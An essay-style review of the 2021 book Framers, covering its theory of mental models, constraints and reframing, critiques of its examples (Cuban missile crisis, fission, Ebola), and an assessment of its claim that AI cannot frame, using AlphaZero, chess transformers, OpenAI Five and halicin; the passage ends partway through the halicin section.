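# Framers (2021): the case that people can build mental models and AI cannot

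## The book and its account of how a frame works

*Framers: Human Advantage in an Age of Technology and Turmoil* is a book about decision-making published in May 2021. Its three authors argue that people decide well because they think in mental models, that anyone can learn to do so more deliberately, and that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot think this way. When the book came out, Kenneth Cukier was a senior editor at *The Economist* and the host of its technology podcast, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger was professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford, and Francis de Véricourt was professor of management science at ESMT Berlin, a business school.

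*Framers* is in effect a sequel to Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's bestseller *Big Data* (2013). In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Framers* podcast, Cukier recalled that critics of the earlier book accused the pair of trusting correlations and giving up on causes. The critics had some grounds, since *Big Data* told readers that knowing what happens is often enough without knowing why. Cukier replied that he and his co-author always assumed the data would sit inside a model, and that "before there's a model, there's a mental model". He said they also had a political motive, because they saw AI improving faster than they had expected while populism and authoritarianism spread, and they feared that people would give machines too much authority. They did not turn against AI, whose benefits Cukier takes as given, but they wanted to write about what people do well after psychologists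 had spent decades cataloguing human failings.

*Framers* came out just before AI changed a great deal. One of its stock examples is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eighteen months after the book, and introduced the general public to large language models. Developers train these AI systems to predict text, then usually train them further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers.

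### What the authors mean by a frame

In *Framers*, a frame is a mental model, a simplified picture of a situation that shows what matters and what could be done. Someone measuring a garden, for example, treats the Earth as flat. The picture is false, but as Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch in *The Framing Phase*, allowing for the curvature would only complicate the calculation. Framing means deliberately using such a picture to produce options before choosing among them. People use frames all day without noticing, and the book is meant to help them do so on purpose.

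*Excerpt of Framers* (Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt, 2021) distinguishes its use of "framing" from the one in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "framing effect" for the way a description influences a choice. For instance, patients accept an operation more readily when they hear its survival rate than the matching death rate. Kahneman and Tversky treated this as a flaw in reasoning. The effect concerns options that somebody has already laid out, whereas framing in the book's sense happens before there are any options.

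*Framers* also distinguishes reframing, its term for replacing one frame with another, from a paradigm shift. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm shift" in 1962 for a change in the ruling concepts of a whole field. Copernicus putting the sun at the centre was both, but most reframings are far smaller and may affect only one person's life.

*Framers* (2021), by Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt, mainly argues that good outcomes depend less on the final choice than on having better alternatives to choose from. This is partly a matter of logic, since even a perfect chooser can do no better than the best option on the list. An energy company that asks which of two sites suits its wind park will never pick a solar farm, however carefully it compares the sites.

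The logic does not show how often people fail because they lack options and how often they choose badly. In many of Kahneman's experiments, people choose badly between two options printed in front of them. De Véricourt accepts that people have these failings, but complains in Haufe New Management's *We see the forest, not just the trees* that attention to them has hidden a strength. A longer list of options also takes longer to go through, which is why the book's account of a frame includes limits as well as imagination.

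### Causality, counterfactuals and constraints

Framers' account of how a frame works starts with causality. People draw on experience, sometimes just one, to form a belief about what causes what that is general enough to apply to new cases. Cukier's example is a cook who has watched butter melt on a stove and can therefore guess what will happen to zinc in a furnace. Mayer-Schönberger contrasts this with a dog that has learned to give a paw for a treat. He says the dog will eagerly repeat the gesture but will never wonder how else it might be cute.

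De Véricourt gives an example with higher stakes. In January 2020, the founders of BioNTech, then a small German company, had data on a modest number of infections, most of them in Wuhan. They combined this with a general picture of how a virus spreads through a network of contacts, foresaw a pandemic, and redirected the company to making a vaccine. Epidemiologists elsewhere were using the same picture that month, so the frame explains how BioNTech could foresee a pandemic from so little data better than it explains why the company acted before Pfizer.

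A causal belief can be wrong, and then everything built on it is wrong too. Cukier admits that people see causes where there are none, but he still thinks the habit of looking for causes is worthwhile, because it rests on the assumption that the world is understandable and repeats itself.

A counterfactual is an imagined state of affairs that differs from the actual one. To build one, a person starts from a belief about what causes what, changes a condition ("what if?"), and imagines what would follow. Cukier illustrates this with climate science. In the 1850s the American scientist Eunice Foote found that carbon dioxide in sunlight grew hotter than ordinary air and took longer to cool. Her finding gave a mechanism for warming, but a record of rising temperatures cannot by itself show that people caused the rise, and nobody can test this by experiment because there is only one Earth. In the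 1980s the climate scientist Inez Fung, working with NASA, compared a simulated Earth with humans on it to a counterfactual one without them. The difference between the two is the human share of the warming.

This kind of imagination has no natural stopping point, so a frame needs constraints that keep the imagined alternatives realistic and few enough to use. Mayer-Schönberger calls the result dreaming with some discipline, and he thinks toddlers already practise it in pretend play, where they invent a world and then keep to its rules.

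The authors offer three rules for choosing constraints.

- **Change what can be changed.** Mayer-Schönberger calls this malleability. An option that waits on divine intervention or on evolution will arrive too late to help anyone.
- **Change as little as possible.** Small changes are likelier to happen and easier to control.
- **Stay consistent.** The limits must not contradict one another, and an imagined world has to obey its own rules all the way through.

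It takes careful thought to tell what can be changed from what is fixed. Mayer-Schönberger mentions an architecture firm that had to accept the physics of heat loss but questioned the habitual assumption that a building needs a machine to heat it. The firm left out the central heating and designed for the warmth that people and electrical appliances already give off, which cut construction and heating costs by 30 percent.

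### The puzzle of the two pitchers

Mayer-Schönberger gave Fitch a small riddle that shows the parts working together. The solver has unlimited water and two unmarked pitchers, one that holds five quarts and one that holds three. The goal is to end up with exactly four quarts in one of them.

It helps to start from the end and ask what would have to be true just before. The large pitcher would hold four quarts if one quart were poured out of it when it was full. Exactly one quart would leave it if the small pitcher had room for only one more, so the small pitcher would already have to hold two. Two quarts remain in the large pitcher when someone fills the small one from it, starting with the large one full. All of this is counterfactual thinking, done before anyone pours any water. The plan then runs forwards as follows, with the contents written as (large, small).

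| Move | Contents | Part of the frame at work |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the large pitcher | (5,0) | Constraint: without markings, only "full" and "empty" are amounts to rely on |
| Pour into the small one until it is full | (2,3) | Causality: pouring moves water and never makes or destroys any, so 5 − 3 = 2 stays behind |
| Empty the small one | (2,0) | Constraint: the water is unlimited, so throwing some away is allowed |
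| Pour the two quarts across | (0,2) | Counterfactual: this sets up the imagined gap of one quart |
| Fill the large pitcher again | (5,2) | Constraint: "full" is again the amount to rely on |
| Top up the small one from the large | (4,3) | Causality: the small one takes 3 − 2 = 1 quart, and 5 − 1 = 4 remain |

The constraints narrow the endless possible water levels to sixteen combinations, because every permitted move leaves at least one pitcher full or empty. A second route to four quarts starts with the small pitcher and takes eight moves instead of six: (0,3), (3,0), (3,3), (5,1), (0,1), (1,0), (1,3), (4,0). Choosing between the two routes takes only a moment once both are known, which illustrates the argument in Framers that the effort lies in finding the options.

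The riddle leaves out a hard part of framing, because its wording supplies the constraints. Outside puzzles, people inherit constraints, often without noticing, and part of the skill is finding one that could be loosened. A favorite example in *Framers* is the 1978 ascent of Mount Everest by Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler, the first without bottled oxygen. Earlier expeditions had hauled oxygen and provisions slowly up the mountain. According to Mayer-Schönberger, Messner and Habeler saw that they could change their speed, and that a climber who goes up and down fast enough spends less time short of air. They still thought about the task as mountaineers, so he counts this as loosening a constraint and not as a new frame.

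### Kennedy's loosened constraint

Mayer-Schönberger's most serious example is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. According to the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted an air strike and then an invasion, while other advisers favoured stern warnings. In Mayer-Schönberger's reading, the generals had left themselves two or three conventional choices by imposing the tight constraint that the United States must destroy the missiles.

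President Kennedy's team knew that the Soviet missiles in Cuba needed fuel, supplies and crews (a causal belief). They asked what would happen if no more of these reached the island, which led them to the idea of a blockade. The team also saw that American missiles in Turkey did little for American security, so removing them could be a concession that let the Soviet leaders save face. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle its missiles there. The United States promised in public not to invade the island and agreed in secret to remove its missiles from Turkey.

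Mayer-Schönberger says the advisers hoped that a blockade could keep the missiles from ever becoming operational, but it did not. An intelligence report on the position on 27 October, in the U.S. State Department's published records, estimated that all 24 medium-range launchers were "now fully operational" and could fire within six to eight hours of an order. The blockade helped in another way. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, it would stop further arms shipments and give Soviet leaders time to find a way to back down, while American forces kept preparing for air strikes and invasion.

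The Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision* notes that Kennedy himself at first favoured air strikes, so this was not a case of a flexible president against rigid generals. The team also kept at least one constraint it might have questioned. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles did "not at all" change the strategic balance, yet Prologue Magazine reports that the president's advisers rejected living with them out of hand because their presence was politically unacceptable.

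So the example supports a narrower claim than the one Mayer-Schönberger draws from it. Giving up the demand for immediate destruction did open up options, and one of them proved better than an invasion, though partly for a reason other than the one he gives. The example is also a single case, which people retell because it ended well.

### Thinking outside the box

De Véricourt goes further in praise of constraints. He told Haufe New Management that "30 years of research on the subject show that you harm people" by urging them to think outside the box, making them less creative, less innovative and worse at making decisions. "The magic is in the box," he said. Research gives fair support to the claim that limits can help people be creative, but very little to the claim that inviting people to ignore limits harms them.

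The phrase "thinking outside the box" may come from a puzzle in which nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to cross them all with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The solution requires lines that extend past the edge of the square. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas*, report that typically fewer than 5 percent of people solve it in ten minutes. In 1981 the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to draw outside the square. People did so and often still failed, so the hint was nearly useless, though not harmful. When Weisberg and Alba also gave people the first line of the solution, 62 percent succeeded.

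Ormerod and colleagues' own experiment is more favorable to de Véricourt. They gave 136 adults either the usual four-line puzzle or a version that allows only three lines. The three-line version had a solution rate of 35 percent, compared with 12 percent for the usual one, even though it looks harder. They attribute this to the obvious first move failing at once when only three lines are allowed, so that people start looking for new ideas sooner.

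Some experiments test the supposed harm more directly by giving some participants a neutral instruction and explicitly asking others to be creative or original. Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2019) pooled 38 such studies, with 165 measured effects, in *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*. The request raised creative performance by 0.26 standard deviations on average, enough to move a participant from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Originality rose by 0.83 standard deviations, while the number of ideas hardly changed.

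These figures need some caution because Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated 25 of the 38 studies as weak and found signs that journals had favoured positive results on originality. The overall effect also lost statistical significance when they removed one or another outlier. Still, 114 of the effects were positive and 46 negative, which is not what we would expect if the request were harmful. A later experiment, *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, found that the request led people to produce fewer ideas, but better and more varied ones.

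A defender of de Véricourt could reply that "be original" is a constraint because it rules out the obvious answers. That seems right, and it would explain why the instruction works. But "think outside the box" then looks like the same sort of constraint, so there is no reason to expect it to do harm.

On the broader idea that limits help, the fullest survey is by Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*. They searched leading management journals from 2000 onwards, started with 3,901 publications and kept 145 studies with relevant evidence. The results conflict, and they conflict for every sort of limit:

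- **Limits on resources such as time and money.** Firms with money to spare spend more on research and file more patents. Yet in one study spare resources reduced exploratory innovation, and in another merely thinking about scarcity made people less likely to fixate on a familiar solution.
- **Limits on procedure.** Employees with more freedom over how they work tend to be more creative, but brainstorming teams with clear rules produce more ideas than teams without them.
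- **Limits on the result.** Product requirements steer designers away from the first solution that comes to mind, and several studies link emissions rules to more patents. Requirements that are too strict leave too few elements to combine.

Acar and colleagues propose that the relationship is an inverted U, with moderate limits working best. They argue that people with no limits fall back on what they already know, while people under too many lose motivation or room to move. Some studies, including several on time pressure at work, found such a curve directly. But a positive, negative or flat result could each come from a different stretch of the same curve, so only studies that cover the whole range can test the proposal.

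Later work has not settled whether constraints help creativity. *[Re]thinking outside the box* (2022), a meta-analysis of 111 published and unpublished studies, found an overall positive relationship between constraints and creativity. *Does Thinking in Opposites in Order to Think Differently Improve Creativity?* cites several experiments in which instructions that narrowed the search made solutions more original. But Said-Metwaly and colleagues found in 12 studies that a longer time limit, or none, raised creative performance by 0.81 standard deviations, though that average too may be inflated. Medeiros considers the academic evidence less conclusive than creative professionals believe, and suggests that the effect depends on how people perceive a constraint.

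This research also bears only indirectly on the book. Acar and colleagues define a constraint as something imposed from outside, such as a deadline or a regulation, while the constraints in *Framers* are mostly ones that thinkers set for their own imagination and can loosen when they like.

The survey found that radical projects often need more freedom than incremental ones, in resources and rules as well as requirements. The advice to stay in the box therefore suits someone improving a bicycle better than it would have suited the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane is one of the book's own examples of what a frame can do.

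## Changing frames, keeping many of them, and what reviewers said

Sometimes no loosening of constraints will save a frame, because the situation has changed too much. A person then has to reframe. The three-page guide at the end of *Framers* sets out an order for doing so, from the easiest option to the hardest:

- **Look in one's own repertoire.** People who know many mental models may already have one that fits. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that he admires Synthesis, an online education service for children. It teaches widely useful ideas such as evolution, homeostasis and the Nash equilibrium.
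- **Borrow from another field.** Cukier's example in the Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast is Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT. Lo wants economists to replace a picture of equilibrium that came from nineteenth-century physics with one of evolution from biology.
- **Invent a new frame.** The authors call this the last resort.

They also advise people to reframe rarely. Mayer-Schönberger argues that reframing seldom works and that people don't get much better at it. People do get better at thinking within a frame, which they practise whenever they wonder who the killer is in a film. According to the guide, repeated reframing is also disorienting. In Baillie Gifford's *Frames of mind* (2022), Mayer-Schönberger warned investors that full reframing often fails and suggested questioning their constraints instead.

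He gives no figures for how often reframing fails. The claim about practice also fits badly with the advice to build a repertoire. If children who learn a dozen models can later switch to the right one, they have become better at reframing. Cukier and colleagues also write that reframing happens "comparatively frequently". The warning makes most sense if it applies only to inventing frames.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone has reframed at all. Mayer-Schönberger told Baillie Gifford that Spotify had questioned the constraint that listeners own their music and keep it on their own devices. The publisher's description of the book on Goodreads instead credits Spotify with "reframing music as an experience". In his review, the writer Calum Chace similarly asks whether Jeff Bezos adapted an old frame or chose a new one when he adopted a business model without profit. Readers who cannot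 tell the difference will struggle to adapt frames often and replace them rarely.

### Hahn, Meitner and the split nucleus

Mayer-Schönberger uses the discovery of nuclear fission to illustrate having to think afresh. As he tells it, the German chemist Otto Hahn bombarded uranium with neutrons, saw a surge of energy, and could not explain it within a chemist's frame. He wrote to the physicist Lise Meitner, who realised that the nucleus had split. Hahn alone won the Nobel Prize for the discovery.

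The historian Roger Stuewer gives a different account. According to Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, the puzzle in Hahn's letter of December 1938 was barium, which Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found among the products of the reaction. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, and physicists expected a neutron to knock only small pieces off a nucleus. Meitner, who had escaped from Nazi Germany that summer, discussed the letter in Sweden with her nephew Otto Frisch, another physicist. They reasoned roughly as follows:

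1. Hahn was too good a chemist to have mistaken something else for barium, so the uranium nucleus must have broken into large parts.
2. Physicists could picture a nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric charge inside pushes it apart.
3. Frisch estimated that the two effects cancel out in a nucleus with a charge of about 100. Uranium's charge is 92, so a small disturbance might stretch the drop into a dumbbell and break it in two.
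4. The two halves would repel each other with an energy of about 200 million electronvolts. Meitner estimated the energy separately, from the masses of nuclei, and got about the same figure.

The liquid-drop model was already ten years old, so this is a poor example of inventing a frame. It is a good example of what people with different knowledge can do together. Meitner had learned in Berlin how physicists used the model to calculate masses, and Frisch had learned in Copenhagen how they used it to study vibrating nuclei. "We put our different kinds of knowledge together," Frisch said later. They also relied on Hahn's chemistry, since their argument began by trusting his finding of barium.

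A chemist's training did not rule out the answer either, since Ida Noddack, a chemist, had suggested in 1934 that a nucleus might break into several large fragments. Van Tiggelen recounts that her suggestion went unnoticed, so a scientific community can have the right idea for years without using it.

### The Ebola forecasts of 2014

De Véricourt uses the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as an example of people choosing between frames. In ESMT Berlin's *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*, he describes the assessments by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) as "same data, different frames, and opposite conclusions". The WHO advised a limited response, while MSF predicted an epidemic on a scale never seen before.

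He and Gilles Hilary had described the case in more detail during the epidemic, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting Ebola*. On 31 March 2014 there were 122 suspected cases, about the average for the 20 outbreaks since 1976 and about a third of the number in the largest. The WHO compared the outbreak with those and on 1 April called it "relatively small still". MSF paid attention to what was unusual. Cases had appeared in several places at once, including Conakry, a city of about two million people. The outbreak was also near where three countries meet, in a region with poor health care where Ebola had not appeared before.

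The two statements were less opposed than de Véricourt suggests, and both could be true at once. The WHO was describing the number of cases so far, whereas MSF called the epidemic unprecedented "in terms of the distribution of cases". They disagreed about how much the unusual distribution mattered.

The WHO also had reasons for caution that had little to do with how it understood the disease. Critics had accused it of alarmism after it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009. In ESMT Berlin's *Death defying decisions*, de Véricourt adds that a wrong decision could have badly damaged the region's economies. He also describes research he did with two colleagues, which concludes that a warning agency with little credibility will play down a risk to gain credibility. Such an agency could understand an outbreak exactly as MSF did and still hold back. In *States of Emergency*, Lakoff questions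 the common view that the WHO was slow.

The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. MSF was right about the danger, but the epidemic was regional, and De Véricourt's later article is wrong to say that it "turned into a global pandemic". The WHO's final count, in June 2016, was 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, with 11,310 deaths. Seven other countries had 36 cases between them.

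### The case for many frames

*Framers* argues that many frames should coexist and compete in a group or society, which it calls frame pluralism, and defends this by its results. Mayer-Schönberger borrows an image from the American social scientist Scott Page, in which a climber on a summit cannot tell whether a higher peak lies elsewhere in the range. Climbing every mountain in turn would take too long, so it is better for people who start in different places to climb their own mountains and compare. Mayer-Schönberger accepts that comparing frames takes time, causes friction and may seem wasteful while circumstances are stable, but he thinks it is useful when they change suddenly.

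In 2004 Page and the economist Lu Hong published a mathematical version of the argument. For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can get from solution 1 or 2 to the best one, but if she starts at 3 she gets stuck there. Bob can get from 3 to 4, but he can't improve on 1 or 2. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores (4 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.75 and Bob scores (1 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.75. Two people who think like Ann still score 3.75, because they get stuck in the same place. Ann and Bob together always reach 4, because Bob can improve on solution 3 when Ann is stuck there.

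Hong and Page's theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability", generalises this. It assumes that nobody can always find the best solution alone, that every solution short of the best can be improved by someone, and that one type of solver is better on average than all the others. A large enough random team will then include every type and will always reach the best solution. A team of the same size picked from the top of a much larger pool will contain only copies of the best type, all with the same blind spot.

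The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this conclusion in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), arguing that the theorem has little mathematical content because its result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The "best" team is one person repeated, while the random team is sure to include, for each obstacle, someone who can get past it. Her argument seems right, so the theorem cannot show that a varied team will beat a team of real experts, who also differ from one another.

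*Framers* needs only the weaker point that a less able colleague can help by getting stuck in different places, which the example of Ann and Bob does illustrate. But Ann and Bob also agree on how many points each solution is worth, so each can recognise the other's improvement. People with different frames often do not agree. In *Framing Decisions* (2021), the Berkman Klein Center's online discussion of the book, Mayer-Schönberger described a forest in which a timber investor sees profit and an environmental activist sees something to preserve. These two could compare solutions at length without agreeing which is better. Page's argument is therefore a much stronger case for including people with different methods than for including people with different goals.

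It is hard to know in advance who thinks differently. Cukier suggests using visible differences such as skin colour, gender, nationality and age as a proxy. The guide also advises each team member to frame a problem alone before anyone shares a view. Research on brainstorming gives this some support. The psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that people working separately produced more ideas in total than the same number working as a group, largely because group members had to wait their turn to speak. But their experiments counted ideas, and many ideas can come from one frame.

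### The one frame to reject

Mayer-Schönberger told the Berkman Klein Center that the political philosophers Hannah Arendt and Judith Shklar are the most important figures in the book's chapter on pluralism. From Arendt the authors take the idea of a plurality of standpoints. He reads her as warning that well-meaning liberals, as well as totalitarians, can slip into believing in a single truth. Shklar adds that people need more than rights, because a right is of little use to someone afraid to exercise it. His own example is European data protection law, which gives individuals rights against Facebook and Google but not the power to challenge such companies.

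Mayer-Schönberger holds that there are hardly any bad frames, only misframing, which means using a frame that does not suit the circumstances or the goal. Framers makes one exception to this pluralism. It rejects any frame that denies the value of all others, because such a frame would destroy the variety the book defends.

One exception seems too few. A reader on Goodreads objects that some frames are bad because their purpose is to harm people, and judging a frame by how well it serves a goal doesn't help when the goal is cruel. Other frames are false. Porchlight, a bookseller, quotes the book's example of Lysenkoism, a Soviet doctrine, also borrowed from another field, that farmers could plant crops close together because members of the same class do not compete. *Framers* argues that single frames fail because they have no rivals. Rival frames would probably have exposed Lysenko's mistake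 sooner, but crops planted that close together would have failed with or without them.

### Power and friction

At the Berkman Klein event in May 2021, Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow of the center who writes about the African philosophy of ubuntu, asked what happens when good frames exist but powerful interests prevent people from choosing them. Mayer-Schönberger agreed that there would be resistance, "because it takes effort" and questions the status quo. He pointed to proposals for public deliberation and the work of the legal theorist Roberto Unger, and said reformers must be persuasive and persistent. He added that societies should sometimes "throw sand into the machine" instead of always seeking smoother coordination.

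That reply deals with habit better than with power. Persuasion may move people who find a new frame tiring, but those who profit from the old one have a reason not to listen. His point about data protection was closer to an answer, since he recognised that the weaker side needs more than permission to object. Malavika Jayaram, who directs the research group Digital Asia Hub, wanted designers to build protections such as privacy into products, so that the burden falls on the most powerful and not on users.

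Urs Gasser, who hosted the event, said that the book gave less prominence to policy and institutions than to individual agility of mind. Mayer-Schönberger replied that he was becoming "less and less convinced that the individual will take care of the problem". He called for education and for organisations that protect their "Cassandras", people who can tell the truth without losing their jobs. This is a change of emphasis from the book, published two weeks earlier. Chace quotes a line from it: "Agility of mind is a project for all of us, individually."

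Gasser also asked whether societies could cope with the friction that many frames create without breaking apart. Mayer-Schönberger conceded that society "is not well-equipped to do that", but he called friction an investment in humanity's survival and said the first task was to create conditions for such exchanges. He did not say how much friction a society can withstand.

### Reviews

Reviewers were mostly friendly. Kirkus Reviews (2021) judged the book less a guide to success than "an astute analysis of problem-solving". Morgan (2022), in *In the frame?*, a review for the British Psychological Society's magazine *The Psychologist*, found the book's support for a true diversity of views refreshing and recommended it for the closing guide, if for nothing else. Penguin quotes the *Financial Times* list of summer books as calling it "a tightly written prescription for smart thinking". *The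 Economist*, which Penguin Random House quotes, found the book a convincing plea for diversity, but Cukier was a senior editor at the magazine.

Readers on Goodreads were less enthusiastic, and the most common of their 568 ratings was three stars out of five. One reader complained that the authors keep the concept of a frame "deliberately fuzzy", and another called the book "packaged common sense" and the closing guide a great disappointment. People who post reviews are not a representative sample of readers, but the complaint about fuzziness fits the trouble with Spotify and Bezos.

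Penguin Random House also quotes Chace's description of the book as "stuffed full of examples", crediting it to *Forbes*. The quotation leaves out his doubt about whether the examples illustrate the advice, and his objection to the authors' choice of opponents. These opponents include "hyper-rationalists", who supposedly want data and algorithms to replace human framing. Chace calls them an Aunt Sally, a target set up to be knocked down. He writes that optimists about AI want it to free people's time for creating, imagining and playing.

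## Why the authors said that AI cannot frame

Whether or not anyone wants algorithms to replace human framing, the authors argue that algorithms could not do it. In interviews and articles from 2021 and 2022 they give these reasons:

1. AI finds patterns in past data and extends them. Mayer-Schönberger told Haufe New Management that this works while the future resembles the past and fails when it does not.
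2. AI has no grasp of causes, so it cannot apply a lesson to a new kind of case. According to Cukier on the Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast, it has to relearn everything from scratch, as an animal does.
3. AI cannot imagine what nobody has recorded. Cukier's example is starting an engine in airless space, which people worked out from a mental model before they had any data.
4. A computer can list alternatives in huge numbers, "half a trillion of them in 30 seconds", but it cannot pick out the useful ones in time.
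5. People must therefore supply the frame, and AI can only work inside it.

Mayer-Schönberger gave the Berkman Klein Center an example of this division of labour between people and technology. A brain surgeon in Boston rehearses operations on a computer model and then on a physical one. The surgeon decides which "what if" questions to ask and uses the technology to see the consequences.

The argument in *Framers* depends mostly on causality. Azhar, in *The Power of Mental Modeling and the Limits of AI*, summarises the authors as arguing that AI lacks imagination because it has no causal model of the world. They are less consistent about counterfactuals. De Véricourt writes that AI cannot think in them at all, while Cukier grants that a computer can produce more of them than anyone could use. Cukier's version is easier to defend, but it implies that the human advantage lies in speed and selection,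 and better programs might reduce that advantage.

The authors also differ in how long they expect people's advantage to last. Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that computers "still can't" devise good options quickly, and that this secures people a central place "for the foreseeable future". The festival HowTheLightGetsIn advertised a talk by Cukier with the claim that AI "could never replicate" human mental models. The organisers may have chosen the word "never", but Cukier and colleagues make a similar claim in the book when they write that no amount of data and processing power could have got from bicycle parts to the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

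Observations of AI systems in 2021 could support Mayer-Schönberger's forecast, but the claim that AI can never frame needs a reason that applies to every possible machine. The main evidence in *Framers* is about three particular machines.

### AlphaZero and the missing squares

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, as Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues explain in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search uses those numbers to guide which continuations it plays out, then chooses the move it has explored most. People supplied the rules, the scoring of results and the program's design, but no human games or advice on strategy.

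Mayer-Schönberger says that such machines "just sample the elements systematically" and cannot reduce countless options to the essential ones. That is a poor description of AlphaZero. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side can lead to about 1.5 million positions (35⁴). During training AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move. It had to ignore nearly all of them, and it played so well because it had learned which positions to ignore. Its search even involves a simple kind of "what if?", since it evaluates positions that have not occurred. But AlphaZero could not question its rules or its goal, which are the constraints that a person might want to loosen.

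Cukier's example is a chessboard with some squares removed. He says the computer "would fall down completely", while a person would adapt. Tomašev and colleagues tried something similar by having AlphaZero play chess under nine altered sets of rules. One version bans castling, another lets pawns move sideways, and a third lets players capture their own pieces. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch for each version, which fits Mayer-Schönberger's remark that AI has to keep starting over.

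But the researchers retrained AlphaZero because they wanted near-perfect play under each set of rules, and they did not test how the original network would have coped. They also did not remove any squares from the board. Mayer-Schönberger had suggested that a machine might find a good solution "1,000 years too late", but AlphaZero can get through the equivalent of decades of human play in a day, so starting over is less of a handicap than it sounds.

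Cukier is right that people adapt easily. Two grandmasters played a match without castling in December 2019, and a tournament in Chennai followed a month later. He is also right that some chess programs cannot adapt. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The leading chess engine, Stockfish, cannot play it because it is designed to play for checkmate.

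That last point comes from *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), in which Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested Cukier's claim more closely. They trained a neural network on more than 500 million positions from ordinary games, each labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. Then they gave it unfamiliar boards without retraining it. The network chose its moves without search, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

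| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than a normal set has | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The fall on shuffled starting positions looks worse than it is, because several opening moves are usually good. About two-thirds of the network's choices there were among Stockfish's top five, compared with only 6 percent on the boards crowded with knights. The network mostly kept to the rules of chess on boards unlike any it had seen, but its strategy carried over much less well. The researchers in this study didn't remove squares either, but their results make a complete collapse seem unlikely for a network of this kind.

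### OpenAI Five and its rewards

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, an AI system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions. De Véricourt argues in ESMT Berlin's article that there were "human mental models under the hood", because people had to specify by hand what the system would be rewarded for.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, confirm this. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to tell from the final result which ones mattered. The team therefore also rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and found them important for successful training. De Véricourt has a point here, because the rewards reflect the team's causal beliefs,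 for example that collecting gold helps a player win.

People also helped by writing fixed scripts for buying items and by giving the network data about the game instead of the picture on the screen. They also limited it to 17 of the game's 117 characters. With 17 characters, two teams can line up in 4,900,896 ways, few enough for a program to evaluate them all in advance and choose a team by considering the opponents' best replies. With all 117, there would be about 22 quadrillion ways. People made the machine's search manageable by choosing a constraint, much as the authors would expect.

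Still, the rewards only specified which outcomes were good, and the network had to learn how to achieve them. Human players don't invent the aim of Dota 2 either. The network came to play differently from people, for example by moving characters around the map more often. Some learning systems don't need such hints. AlphaZero learned from wins, draws and losses alone, though in a much shorter game.

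The project also counts against the idea that AI must start over whenever something changes. The game and the program changed about every two weeks, and Berner and colleagues developed a method for transferring the trained network to each new version and training it further. They did this more than twenty times, once only eight days before the match with the champions. Much of what the network had learned clearly carried over, although a fresh network trained for two months on the final version alone won over 98 percent of its games against the old one.

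OpenAI let the public challenge the system to find out whether unusual play would defeat it. The system won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, although in many of those wins the opponents gave up early. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

### Halicin

Halicin is a possible antibiotic that researchers at MIT announced in 2020. *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how they found it. They first tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*. Only 120 cut the bacteria's growth by the required 80 percent, though De Véricourt writes that the 2,335 compounds had antimicrobial properties. The researchers' neural network needed the failures too, to learn what distinguishes a molecule that works from one that doesn't. It built a description of each molecule from its atoms and bonds, and used this to estimate the probability that the molecule would stop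 *E. coli* from growing.

The team then applied the network to a library of 6,111 compounds that other researchers had investigated as drugs. In laboratory tests, 51 of the 99 highest-ranked new compounds worked, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked. Halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes, ranked only 89th. The researchers chose it from the 51 because it was unlike the training molecules, had low predicted toxicity and was at an early enough stage of development. It worked against tuberculosis bacteria and many drug-resistant strains of other species. In mice, it reduced a resistant wound infection to below the detectable level in five of six animals and cleared a gut infection in all four treated.

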